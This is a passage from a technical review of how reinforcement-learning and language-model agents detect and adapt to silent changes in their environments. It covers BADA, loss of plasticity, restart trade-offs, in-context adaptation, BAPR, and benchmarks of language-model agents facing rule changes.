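This is close to zero when p is close to zero, so the lack of exploration that delays detection also slows relearning. With a step size of 1 and exact slopes, a policy takes about 22 updates to reach an even split if p starts at 10 per cent, about 180 if it starts at 1 per cent, and about 1,700 if it starts at 0.1 per cent.

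Exploration methods differ in how much variety they preserve. When Balloch lengthened the thigh of a simulated walker, NoisyNets and DIAYN adapted best of the 11 methods tested. NoisyNets adds learned noise to the network's weights, and DIAYN rewards the agent for developing distinguishable skills.

BADA (Behavior-Aware Detection and Adaptation) pushes the policy away from its old behaviour after an alarm. Liu, Lu and colleagues, in *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, presented it in 2024. It works as follows:

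1. In each round of training, a small network turns the agent's recent sequences of states, actions and rewards into points in a "behaviour space".
2. BADA measures the Wasserstein distance between this round's points and the last round's, which is the least total movement that would turn one set into the other.
3. It shuffles the two sets together many times and recalculates the distance. If few of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one, it raises an alarm.
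4. After an alarm, it changes the training objective.

The normal objective is the policy's estimated reward minus W(P, P_last), a penalty for moving too far from the last round's behaviour. After an alarm, BADA keeps this penalty and adds a bonus:

reward − W(P, P_last) + δ W(P, P_old)

P_old is the policy's behaviour just before the alarm, and δ is the distance measured at the alarm. In the first update, P_last and P_old are the same, so the two terms combine into (δ − 1)W. If δ is below 1, this loosens the restraint on the policy, and if δ is above 1, it pushes the policy away from its old behaviour. The paper's text describes a push that weakens gradually as the policy moves away, but the printed algorithm applies the push only in rounds that trigger an alarm.

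Liu and colleagues tested BADA in scenarios from ViZDoom, a first-person shooting game. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes detected. A perfect score is 1. BADA scored between 0.78 and 0.95 in four scenarios, and the best alternative in each scored between 0.56 and 0.80. BADA's score fell from 0.89 with two changes to 0.56 with nine, probably because the policy had not settled before the next change. BADA also recovered faster than PPO restarted from scratch when both were given the times of the changes.

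Most of these changes were visible, such as darker lighting or a different map. The least visible change was a reduction in the number of enemies, and BADA scored lowest on it. These results therefore provide little evidence about silent changes.

The shuffling test can also raise false alarms in a fixed environment, because it controls the alarm rate only when behaviour has not changed, and a learning agent's behaviour changes whenever its policy does. A false alarm pushes the agent away from a policy that works, though the push is limited if the measured distance is small. BADA stores only the behaviour from before the latest alarm. If regime A returns after regime B, the agent moves away from B's behaviour but has no stored copy of A's to return to.

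*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, 2024) describes three further methods, including FDA, which detects changes from surprise and uses selected past trajectories to guide the new policy. FDA is meant to preserve useful old behaviour, whereas BADA is meant to move the agent away from it.

### Networks that stop learning

An agent with fresh data and plenty of exploration may still fail to learn if its network has lost plasticity, the ability to fit new objectives. Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, which is poor performance on old tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues published the standard demonstration, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO and changed the friction between its feet and the floor every 2 million steps.

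PPO performed well until the first change, then got steadily worse over the following ones. Retuning its optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Adding L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, largely preserved PPO's ability to adapt. So did combining L2 regularisation with continual backpropagation, which regularly gives a tiny share of little-used units new random weights. These results are averages over 100 runs.

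A second experiment kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. The loss can therefore happen even when the rules don't change. As an agent learns, its behaviour changes the data it learns from, so its network has to keep adjusting to new data even when the friction stays the same. In the collapsed networks, most units had become inactive, and the weights had grown steadily.

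*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already reported the same problem in DQN and Rainbow, two methods that learn action values with a network. Changing the network's activation function reduced the problem but didn't help the agents reuse what they had learned. In an early version of the ant experiment, reported in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), continual backpropagation only partly preserved plasticity. The 2024 results supersede that finding only for continual backpropagation combined with slight L2 regularisation, because performance without the regularisation was very sensitive to the settings.

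Remedies for plasticity loss don't always carry over from one kind of agent to another. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) studied agents that, like those trained with PPO, learn only from data collected with their current policy. Several remedies developed for other settings failed, and some did worse than no remedy. A group of methods they call "regenerative" helped consistently, both in grid worlds and in harder video games.

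Research in 2026 has concentrated on causes. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, connect the problem to fading exploration. A PPO agent with continuous actions usually computes a mean action μ and draws its actual action from a bell curve around it, with standard deviation σ. Training tends to shrink σ. The gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to μ is

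(a − μ)/σ²

and since a typical action lies about σ away from μ, this is roughly 1/σ in size. The curvature of the objective grows as 1/σ². If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, gradients become about ten times as large and the curvature about a hundred times as large. Updates become unstable once the learning rate exceeds about 2 divided by the curvature, so a rate that was safe early in training can wreck the policy later.

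Grieco and colleagues prove lower bounds with these growth rates. The bounds contain other quantities that could shrink along with σ, so the proofs alone do not establish that gradients blow up in every real training run. The researchers also report experiments in which known remedies worked by indirectly affecting σ, and tests on a real robot arm. If they are right, keeping some exploration would help an agent both find a better action and learn from it.

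Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite symptom in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, where gradients become too small. Their remedy, Sample Weight Decay, restores gradient size and improved learning across several algorithms and networks. The two findings needn't conflict, because Wu and colleagues study agents that learn from replay buffers, while Grieco and colleagues study PPO. But they make it unlikely that plasticity loss has a single cause, and a remedy that enlarges gradients could help one kind of agent and harm the other.

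Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added controlled noise to three simulated control tasks. The noise could speed up plasticity loss in the harder tasks but sometimes helped preserve plasticity in easier ones. Methods that preserve plasticity helped in the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with the noise in the observations. Combining two of these methods, resets and layer normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network), worked worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. In the hardest settings, unstable value estimates did more damage than gradual loss of plasticity.

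Most of these experiments change the environment abruptly or not at all. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) instead lets the slipperiness of a floor or the mass of a robot's body drift continually, which is more like the gradual effect of physical wear.

L2 regularisation and continual backpropagation run all the time, so they don't need a detector to signal a change. They are more likely to cause problems when an old regime returns. During regime B, continual backpropagation could overwrite a unit that the agent hardly uses then but will need when regime A returns.

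### Starting again

Restarting an agent removes its stale values, old data and overconfidence, and replaces a network that has become worse at learning. In the ant experiment, PPO did well for its first 2 million steps but got steadily worse as it kept learning through changes in friction. Restarting it at each change would presumably repeat its early performance. But a restart also discards everything the agent learned that still applies, such as how to stand up.

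Whether an agent should restart after an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be true. Suppose a restarted agent needs R steps to become good, an agent that continues from its old weights needs F steps to recover from a real change, and both lose the same reward per step in the meantime. Restarting loses R steps of reward whether or not the environment has changed. Continuing loses F steps of reward if it has changed and none if it hasn't. Restarting is therefore better only if the probability of a real change exceeds R/F. With R = 10,000 and F = 40,000, that threshold is 25 per cent. If R is larger than F, the agent should never restart.

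One might expect continuing to be much cheaper when only a small part of the environment has changed. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, prove that in the worst case it isn't. They change a single action in a single state by moving probability from one next state to another, and ask how much computation it takes to keep the optimal value approximately correct. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, each such change needs an average of about

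(SAH)^(1−o(1))

operations over a long sequence of changes, where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as the problem grows. For a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, this is on the order of a billion operations, close to the work of going through the whole problem again. Even a rough answer is this hard. No faster method can reliably tell whether the best policy earns at least H/4 at some point or at most H/100 throughout.

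Agents that keep learning are slow to recover because the values they learn depend on one another. If one door in a maze closes, the best direction may change in almost every room. Papadimitriou and Peng build such a maze-like problem from a question about overlapping sets. Their proof assumes that this question has no fast solution, an assumption called the strong exponential time hypothesis, which is widely accepted but unproven.

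Adding a new action is much easier. The work required grows with H⁵/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, but hardly at all with the number of states. A new action can only raise values, so an algorithm can wait until a state's value has risen noticeably before updating other states to reflect it. This shortcut fails when existing actions change, because values can then rise and fall repeatedly.

The theorem is about the computation an agent needs, not the experience, and it assumes the algorithm is told exactly what has changed. It therefore applies to announced changes as well as silent ones, but an agent facing a silent change must also discover it. The theorem covers exact tables of states, and Papadimitriou and Peng only conjecture a similar result for agents that approximate values with a network. It also describes the worst case, and ordinary tasks may be far easier. Still, it gives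 some support to methods such as DARLING that restart after an alarm. Papadimitriou and Peng suggest exploring further after a change and restarting when this stops helping.

### Storing and editing models

If old regimes return, an agent can avoid relearning by keeping what it learned about each one. Da Silva, Basso and colleagues proposed this in 2006 with RLCD (reinforcement learning with context detection). The agent keeps a set of models, each with its own policy, and a running score of how well each model predicts recent transitions and rewards. It follows the policy of the model with the best score. If every score is too low, it creates a new model and starts learning from scratch.

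At the gates, an agent with accurate models of both regimes only has to decide which one fits. CUSUM, the running total of evidence described earlier, needs about 8 steps to do this, and the agent can then go right immediately instead of waiting 22 steps for its estimates to cross. The saving is much greater in tasks that take millions of steps to learn. A false alarm also does less harm than it would if the agent restarted. The agent uses the wrong model for about 8 steps and loses about 5 units of reward, but its old model is almost intact when it switches back.

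The bank of models doesn't help with a regime the agent has never encountered. If noise makes the agent create models too readily, it ends up with several models of the same regime, each trained on less data. Liu and colleagues also say that RLCD does not work well in complex scenarios. Agents that use a single network to infer the regime from recent history have largely replaced it.

Balloch's WorldCloner edits one model instead of storing several. It represents a grid world with symbolic rules, such as when a key opens a door. When a transition contradicts a rule, WorldCloner splits the rule and adds a new one for the observed case. It then trains the policy on situations simulated with the corrected rules, so the agent needs fewer steps in the real environment.

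Balloch compared WorldCloner with PPO and DreamerV2, a version of Dreamer, over three runs each.

| Hidden change | Result |
|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | DreamerV2 adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO |
| Harmful lava becomes safe and opens a shortcut | WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, and DreamerV2 never found the shortcut |
| Safe lava becomes harmful | WorldCloner and DreamerV2 adapted equally fast, and PPO never regained full performance |

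DreamerV2's failure in the second row resembles that of Dyna-Q, whose own data never showed the shortcut.

WorldCloner can edit a rule after a single contradiction because the same action in the same situation always has the same result in these grid worlds. At the noisy gates, it would need to use probabilities or require more evidence before changing a rule. If an old rule returned, WorldCloner might have to correct its model again, but this would probably take far less experience than retraining a network.

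### Whether deployed agents should keep learning

Developers usually avoid all these problems by freezing the policy before release and retraining it when performance drops. Behdin and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when a trustworthy reward signal is still available after release and the environment is too complex for the agent to master in advance, which they call "measurable" deployment. They say that no policy the agent can reach under these conditions is good enough to keep forever, so the best agents never stop learning. Their argument excludes solved problems such as checkers and systems that get no reliable reward after release.

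In Behdin and colleagues' own experiment, the Rusting Pendulum, an agent has to swing a rod upright and hold it there while friction in the joint slowly increases. The agent observes the rod's position and speed but not the friction. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a frozen copy of the policy. The copies did as well as the learner on a normal pendulum once the learner had converged, but on the rusting one they got worse as friction outgrew the torques they had learned to use. The learner stayed near the best attainable performance for most of the 250,000 steps, and the researchers saw the same trend in 30 runs.

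This is good evidence that a frozen policy can fail under gradual wear, but the conditions were easy for the learner. It received a reward at every step, and the old behaviour visibly stopped working. It also used a simple linear method with seven possible actions, so it wasn't exposed to the collapse that Dohare and colleagues observed in deep networks.

The commercial examples are larger. Cursor Tab suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on users' reactions and releases new versions in cycles that take 1.5 to 2 hours. With this method, it made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Lyft used online learning to match drivers with riders and attributed over $30 million in extra annual revenue to it. Neither result separates the benefit of following changes from the benefit of training on more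 and better data. Cursor's system is also close to the practice that Behdin and colleagues criticise, since each version is fixed until the next release, although Cursor replaces versions very quickly.

The case for freezing a policy is that engineers can run it through thousands of situations, list its failures and set limits on its use. Each weight update makes those results less reliable. The ant experiment with constant friction strengthens this case considerably, because a copy frozen at 3 million steps would have gone on walking, while the agent that kept learning ended up failing in every episode. A faulty reward signal, like the zeroed rewards in Gou and Lu's experiments, would also corrupt a learning agent but would not change a frozen agent's weights.

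Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't safe in a changing world, because it either degrades or needs people to step in. That is true, but it doesn't make a learning agent safe. A frozen policy may fail in regimes where engineers haven't tested it. A learning agent shares that risk, and it may also get worse in a regime it had already mastered. Freezing is the better choice if changes are rare and a failed update could be dangerous. If changes are frequent and mistakes do little harm, as with code suggestions, the case for continued learning is stronger.

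The two sides differ less in practice than in principle. Behdin and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy, and Lyft validated its system by alternating it with other policies before releasing it globally. A developer can also let a copy of the agent learn in the background and release it only after it passes tests, but the testing time is part of the adaptation lag. If the tests take two hours, the agent will act on the old rules for at least two hours after each change, however fast the copy learns.

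## Agents that adapt through memory with fixed weights

An agent with fixed weights can still change its behaviour if its input includes its recent actions and their outcomes. At the gates, such an agent could keep a list of recent results and go to the gate with the best ones. After a swap, new results change the list and therefore the agent's choice. Because the agent needs no weight updates, it can recover within a few steps if it uses the list well.

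In general, its policy has the form

π(a | o, C)

where o is the current observation and C is the context, meaning the record of past observations, actions and rewards that the agent can consult. The weights are the same at every step, so any change in how the agent responds to o must come from a change in C.

### How fixed weights learn to adapt

Agents acquire this ability through meta-learning, which means training on many tasks with different hidden rules. An agent can earn a high average return across the tasks only if it works out which task it is facing, so training rewards it for using its history well.

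In RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, the agent is a recurrent network. At each step it receives an observation along with its last action and reward, and it carries a set of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next step. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes as the agent gathers evidence about its current task.

VariBAD, introduced by Zintgraf and colleagues in 2020, explicitly represents the agent's belief about its task. A recurrent network uses recent experience to estimate the hidden task and the uncertainty of that estimate. The policy receives both, so it can learn to explore while uncertainty is high and exploit the estimate once uncertainty is low.

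Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues developed for legged robots in 2021, uses two networks. In simulation, a base policy learns to walk using a compressed description of hidden conditions such as friction and load. A second network learns to estimate this description from the robot's recent states and actions. The real robot has only the estimate, but when the floor becomes slippery, the estimate changes and the robot can adjust its gait. The second network doesn't receive rewards, so it can't detect a change in rewards alone.

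More recent agents use transformers, networks that can draw on any entry in a long context. Run and Ding describe two main ways to train them. Algorithm distillation trains a transformer on the learning histories of another reinforcement-learning algorithm. The actions in these histories improve over time, so a transformer that predicts them well also learns to improve its own actions. Supervised pretraining gives the transformer examples from a task and trains it to choose good actions in that task. Researchers call the result of either method in-context reinforcement learning.

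These methods can handle rules that require opposite actions, as Benad and colleagues found with reversed controls, but they tested only rules that stayed fixed within each episode. If the rules change during an episode, the context contains evidence about both the old and new rules.

### When old evidence outweighs new

Run and Ding call it "context inertia" when a long record of the old regime outweighs the new evidence, so the agent changes its behaviour late even though it receives the new rewards. They call a related failure "stale imitation", in which the agent keeps copying the actions that earned high rewards before the change.

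Suppose an always-left agent averages its last 50 outcomes and switches gates when the average falls below one half. In regime A, the average is about 0.8. After a swap, each step replaces an old outcome with a new one, so after n steps the expected average is

0.8 − 0.6n/50

which takes 25 steps to fall to 0.5. If the agent averages only its last 5 outcomes, the expected average is below 0.5 after 3 steps. But five outcomes are weak evidence. In regime A, about 6 per cent of five-step windows contain at least three shut gates, and the agent would then leave the better gate for no reason.

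| Outcomes averaged | Steps for the expected average to reach 0.5 or less | Windows below 0.5 in regime A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5.8% |
| 11 | 6 | 1.2% |
| 21 | 11 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 25 | Under 0.001% |

The best window length depends on how often the gates swap. Suppose the agent knows that the gates can only swap, so it learns as much from one gate as from the other. With a window of 5 outcomes, it loses about 0.035 units of reward per step through wrong switches. With a window of 50, it makes almost no wrong switches but loses about 13 more units after every swap. The shorter window is therefore better if swaps are less than about 380 steps apart.

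A belief-based agent can balance speed and accuracy better. Given the opening probabilities in both regimes and a swap rate of 0.01 per step, it responds to a swap after about 4 steps on average. In an unchanged regime, it prefers the wrong gate less than 2 per cent of the time. The swap rate stops the agent from becoming too certain. Even after a long run of open left gates, it still gives regime B a probability of about 0.3 per cent, so three shut gates in a row are just enough to make it favour regime B.

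### What training on fixed tasks teaches

An agent has to learn how quickly evidence goes out of date, and it can't learn this from tasks that never change partway through. In such a task, the correct belief about a hidden rule ξ is

b(ξ) ∝ p(ξ) × Π p_ξ(o′, r | o, a)

where p(ξ) is the probability of the rule before any evidence, and the product covers every step in the context. A step from long ago counts as much as the latest one. This is right if a single rule produced all the data, and training on fixed tasks pushes the agent towards it, because doubting a well-established rule only loses reward.

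After 100 steps of regime A at the gates, an agent with this belief would need about 100 steps of regime B before the odds were even. Its evidence adds up like a CUSUM total without the reset at zero. An agent trained on gates with a swap rate of 0.01 would have learned a rule that takes about 4 steps. A real network only approximates either rule, and its limited memory may make it forget some old evidence by accident.

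Run and Ding argue that a transformer trained by algorithm distillation only on histories of fixed tasks may also learn to keep trusting behaviour that once earned high rewards. Training a model to predict the next action can reward it for copying actions from its context after they have stopped working. Developers often remove poor episodes from training data, but these may be the ones that show a rule failing. Run and Ding suggest training on contexts that combine episodes from before and after a change, with the same observations but different rewards.

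A longer context doesn't necessarily help, because it can hold more old evidence as well as more new evidence. Looking up similar past situations doesn't necessarily help either. Every stored step at the gates has the same picture, so a search for similar observations would return steps from both regimes.

### What researchers have tested

In a July 2026 survey, Run and Ding found that many evaluations of in-context reinforcement learning measure performance on new tasks or improvement with a longer context. An agent can do well on both measures and still fail when its task changes halfway through an episode. In work on fixed tasks, researchers often don't measure recovery time and rarely test whether outdated context harms decisions. Some recent studies of lifelong and continual learning address changes during use, but the field has no common standard for reporting them.

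If the experimenter clears an agent's context when the environment changes, the agent never has to choose between old and new evidence. If a task label announces each change, success may show only that the agent can read the label. Run and Ding want researchers to state which kind of change they tested and how the agent could find out about it.

They also propose tests that isolate the effect of old evidence. To measure context inertia, an experimenter can vary the amount of old evidence while keeping the new evidence fixed. At the gates, for example, the agent could receive the same 10 outcomes from regime B after 0, 50 or 500 outcomes from regime A. Comparing the agent with a copy whose context starts at the change point would show how much the old evidence delays recovery. A fair test should also include a return to an old regime, because otherwise an agent that forgets everything would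 look ideal.

### BAPR and a belief over known regimes

If designers know the possible regimes, the agent doesn't need to learn a new behaviour for each. *BAPR* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to motors whose response to commands changes silently. The method keeps one policy frozen, infers how the motors currently respond and translates the policy's commands accordingly. Earlier versions of the paper described a different method.

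In the main test, HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, has six motor channels and four regimes. Each regime reverses a different set of three channels. At every step, BAPR does the following:

1. Five networks estimate, from the robot's states before and after the last step, which signal reached the motors.
2. BAPR compares this estimate with the signal that the last command would have produced in each regime, and updates the probability of each regime.
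3. It takes the most probable regime and reverses the affected commands before sending them, so that the robot moves as the policy intended.

The update has two safeguards against becoming too certain. It assumes a 0.2 per cent chance of a switch at each step, which keeps every regime's probability above about 1 in 1,500 before new evidence arrives. It also raises the old probabilities to the power 0.98, which shrinks the weight of earlier evidence by 2 per cent per step, so evidence from 50 steps ago has about 36 per cent of its original weight.

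Zhang and colleagues tested reinforcement-learning policies from 10 training seeds on 1,000-step episodes in which the environment changed silently every 250 steps. The tests included SAC, a standard learning algorithm, and ESCP, a recurrent agent designed for sudden changes.

| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
| BAPR's policy without translated commands | 340 |
| ESCP | 2,046 |
| SAC | 2,287 |
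| BAPR | 3,297 |
| BAPR's policy, told the true regime | 3,422 |

BAPR first identified the correct regime a median of 3 steps after a switch, and its belief was correct on 98.55 per cent of steps. The robot may take longer to recover, since the 3 steps cover only detection. But the policy has nothing to relearn, and its return was only 125 below that of the same policy with perfect information.

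BAPR still failed the test the researchers had set in advance. It had to beat each rival on at least 8 of the 10 seeds, but it beat SAC on only 7. Knowing the true regime also had to raise the return at least 10 per cent above SAC's on 8 seeds, but did so on only 7. The average advantage over SAC was 1,010, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 392 to 1,628, so the benefit is probably real, but it depends on how well the underlying policy was trained.

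The cost of a wrong belief depends on what the robot is doing. If BAPR gets the sign of a channel wrong, a command q becomes −q. The squared error in the motor signals is

4 Σ q_j², summed over the channels with the wrong sign

so a mistake about an idle motor does no immediate harm. An idle motor also provides no evidence about its own sign, which makes its reversal a dormant change.

A more accurate belief did not produce more reward in Reacher, a task in which a simulated arm moves to a target. Accumulating evidence over time, instead of using only the latest step, raised the belief's accuracy from 51 to 81 per cent. Average returns were −6.76 with accumulation and −6.47 without, a difference within the margin of error. The accumulated evidence may have helped mainly when mistakes had little effect on reward, or it may have slowed the response just after a switch.

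In another Reacher test, some regimes also swapped the two motor channels. BAPR detected 223 of 225 switches, with a median delay of 12 steps. Each regime lasted 50 steps, so the arm typically spent about a quarter of that time using the wrong translation.

BAPR requires every regime to be known in advance, and its estimating networks were trained on extra data labelled with the correct regime. It can't handle an unknown change in mass or friction, or a worn motor whose remaining strength nobody has measured.

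### EvoBelief and rules that can be withdrawn

A language-model agent reads a text record of its situation and writes its next action. Its weights normally stay fixed during use, so it can adapt only through that record or through notes stored outside the model. Developers often train such models with reinforcement learning before release, but many studies of how they adapt involve no further training.

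EvoBelief, which Wang and colleagues tested in MiniGrid with the released version of Claude Haiku 4.5, adapts through memory while the model's weights stay fixed. It stores possible rules about the environment, such as "toggling the door while holding the blue key opens it". When a prediction fails, or when the agent doesn't know something that affects its next decision, the system forms a hypothesis and can run an experiment to test it. A rule may guide the agent's plans only after it has worked with at least two different sets of objects in at least two episodes. If later evidence contradicts the rule, the system narrows or withdraws it.

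In the main tests, the working key changes silently halfway through each stream of episodes, and the task also has an unexpected requirement. In one version, the agent can lift the target box only when its hands are empty and the door is shut. In the other, the working key only unlocks the door, and the agent has to toggle the door again with empty hands to open it. A simpler version of the task has neither requirement.

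In the main comparison, which uses three random seeds set aside before the tests, EvoBelief succeeded in 69.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 1.3 per cent for the same agent without learned rules. These figures include episodes from before the key changed. The table shows results before and after the change separately.

| Task | Agent | Success before the change | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
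| With an unexpected requirement | Without learned rules | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| With an unexpected requirement | EvoBelief | 63.3% | 75.8% |
| Simpler version | Without learned rules | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| Simpler version | EvoBelief | 83.3% | 78.3% |

The agent without learned rules was already failing before the change, so the change can't explain its low score. In the simpler version, it had learned no rule about the blue key that could become outdated, and its success rate barely changed. The comparison is good evidence that EvoBelief can discover hidden rules and replace one that stops working. It doesn't measure how badly an agent would do if it had learned the old rule and couldn't discard it.

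Without experiments, the agent's success rate fell to 0.4 per cent on the seeds used for development, because it never gathered enough evidence to approve the crucial rules. Planning with the stored rules mattered less. When the system could run experiments and learn rules but not carry out plans based on them, it still succeeded in 57.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 69.6 per cent for the full system on the same seeds, because the experiments themselves often brought the agent close to the goal.

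Wang and colleagues trace one stream in detail but don't report an average adaptation lag. The old door rule failed in the first two episodes after the change, which was enough for the agent to reopen the question of how the door worked. The agent succeeded again in the fourth episode and confirmed the new rule with an experiment in the sixth.

EvoBelief, like WorldCloner, can correct a rule this quickly because its grid worlds are deterministic. At the noisy gates, a system that withdrew a rule after two failures would abandon "the left gate opens" about every 10 steps in regime A. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random environments would need statistical tests instead of simple counts.

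### AdaExploreBench and the wrong kind of testing

EvoBelief has a built-in procedure for experiments. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether language models decide for themselves to look for a change. It used eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, without further training.

In each episode, the agent handles batches of cases in a setting such as finance or healthcare. It sees several measurements for each case and chooses one of four actions, ranging from the weakest intervention to the strongest. A hidden rule determines which action is best. Before each batch, the agent can invent test cases and see how well each action would do on them. Partway through the episode, without the agent being told, one factor in the rule is replaced by another and a third starts to have the opposite effect. The agent's context includes its own tests and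 the scores of its past decisions, but not the details of the cases it has already handled.

The main score is 0 for random choices and 100 for perfect ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9 and the weakest model 8.1. Six models scored clearly above chance before the change, and they lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. They recovered only partly before the episode ended, with each still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level over the last two batches.

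The agents were also asked to describe the rule just before the change and at the end of the episode. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3 per cent of eligible episodes. The figure was 65.6 per cent for GPT-6 Luna and 54.2 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B.

An agent whose description of the rules stays the same after a change may have failed for different reasons. It may have run no useful tests after the change, seen contradictory results but kept its old explanation, or never identified the factor that changed. Agents' descriptions were often correct but incomplete, and a change in an overlooked factor would not contradict them.

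When agents had to run tests before every batch, the average number of different test cases rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but the score fell by 2.0 points. A test case helps only if the old and new rules give different results for it. Repeating a case from before the change makes such a difference easy to see, and agents that did this more often tended to identify the change more accurately. This is only a correlation, and the benchmark doesn't directly measure how informative each test was.

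The agents did better when they didn't have to collect all the evidence themselves. Leaving past cases in the context raised the average score by 9.4 points, while removing the rule change raised it by 6.2. But Qwen3.8-27B did worse with the past cases available and ran far fewer tests. Wang and colleagues suggest it may have relied on outdated evidence.

Even agents that noticed a change could misidentify it. In 17.7 per cent of episodes, they identified the replaced factor but missed the reversed one, while the opposite happened in 4.1 per cent. To recognise a reversal, an agent has to have learned which way the factor worked before, and then infer that it now works the other way.

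### Terminal agents that notice but don't adapt

An agent may also notice that something is wrong and fail to act on it. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They took tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve and found an assumption behind each solution, such as that it could write files to a certain directory. They then changed the environment to make the assumption false, but kept the instructions and the test for success the same. They checked that the old solution failed and that another one worked.

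The change is already in place when the agent starts, so the agent's outdated expectations come from its training rather than from evidence in its context. The study therefore tests how an agent revises a familiar strategy, but not how it responds to a change partway through a task.

Seven released models each attempted every task five times. On the simplest set of tasks, their average success rate fell from 84.1 per cent in the original environments to 53.4 per cent in the changed ones. On two harder sets, it fell from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent. Telling the agents what had changed, but not how to respond, recovered an average of 71.7 per cent of the loss on the simplest set.

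Despite that recovery, the step-by-step records show that the agents' problem is not simply that they fail to notice the change. For two of the models, the table gives the percentage of attempts on the first set that reached each stage.

| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something had changed | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Worked out what had changed | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5 | 47.1 |

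Both models recognised the change equally often, but Grok-4.20 was much less likely to find the cause or try something else. Models that adapted poorly were more likely to repeat a command that had already failed. GPT-5.5 had an advantage because the researchers kept only changed tasks that it had solved at least once. GPT-5.5 also labelled the stages, so the exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate.

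Singh and colleagues counted the extra turns agents took in a changed environment, though they did not measure adaptation lag. A turn is one round of reasoning, command and result. The models that adapted best took 1.4 to 2.2 extra turns on average, and those that adapted worst took less than one extra turn, partly because they gave up early. A short attempt in this setting may therefore mean that the agent failed to adapt.

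Unlike the other two studies of language-model agents, this one also used reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on the same number of tasks in each condition. The table shows the model's success rates on separate test tasks.

| Training | Original environments | Changed environments | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in the study | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
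| GRPO, original environments only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| ECHO, original environments only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
| GRPO, half in changed environments | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| GRPO, each task in both environments | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| The same, with the purpose of each action stated | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Ordinary GRPO training widened the gap between the model's success rates in the original and changed environments from 29 to 46 percentage points. Both rates rose by a little over half, so the model still succeeded about a fifth as often in changed environments as in the original ones. Training in changed environments raised that ratio to about half, with almost no loss of performance in the original ones. This fits the argument that agents learn to adapt when their training requires it.

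Another training method, ECHO, also helped, more than tripling success in changed environments without using any in training. In the last row of the table, the model also had to label each action as meant to carry out the plan, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Extra rewards for particular sequences of these labels added less than one percentage point at best, and one version reduced success in changed environments to 25.1 per cent. As in the key-and-chest study, rewards could strengthen a useful change of strategy only after the model had produced one.
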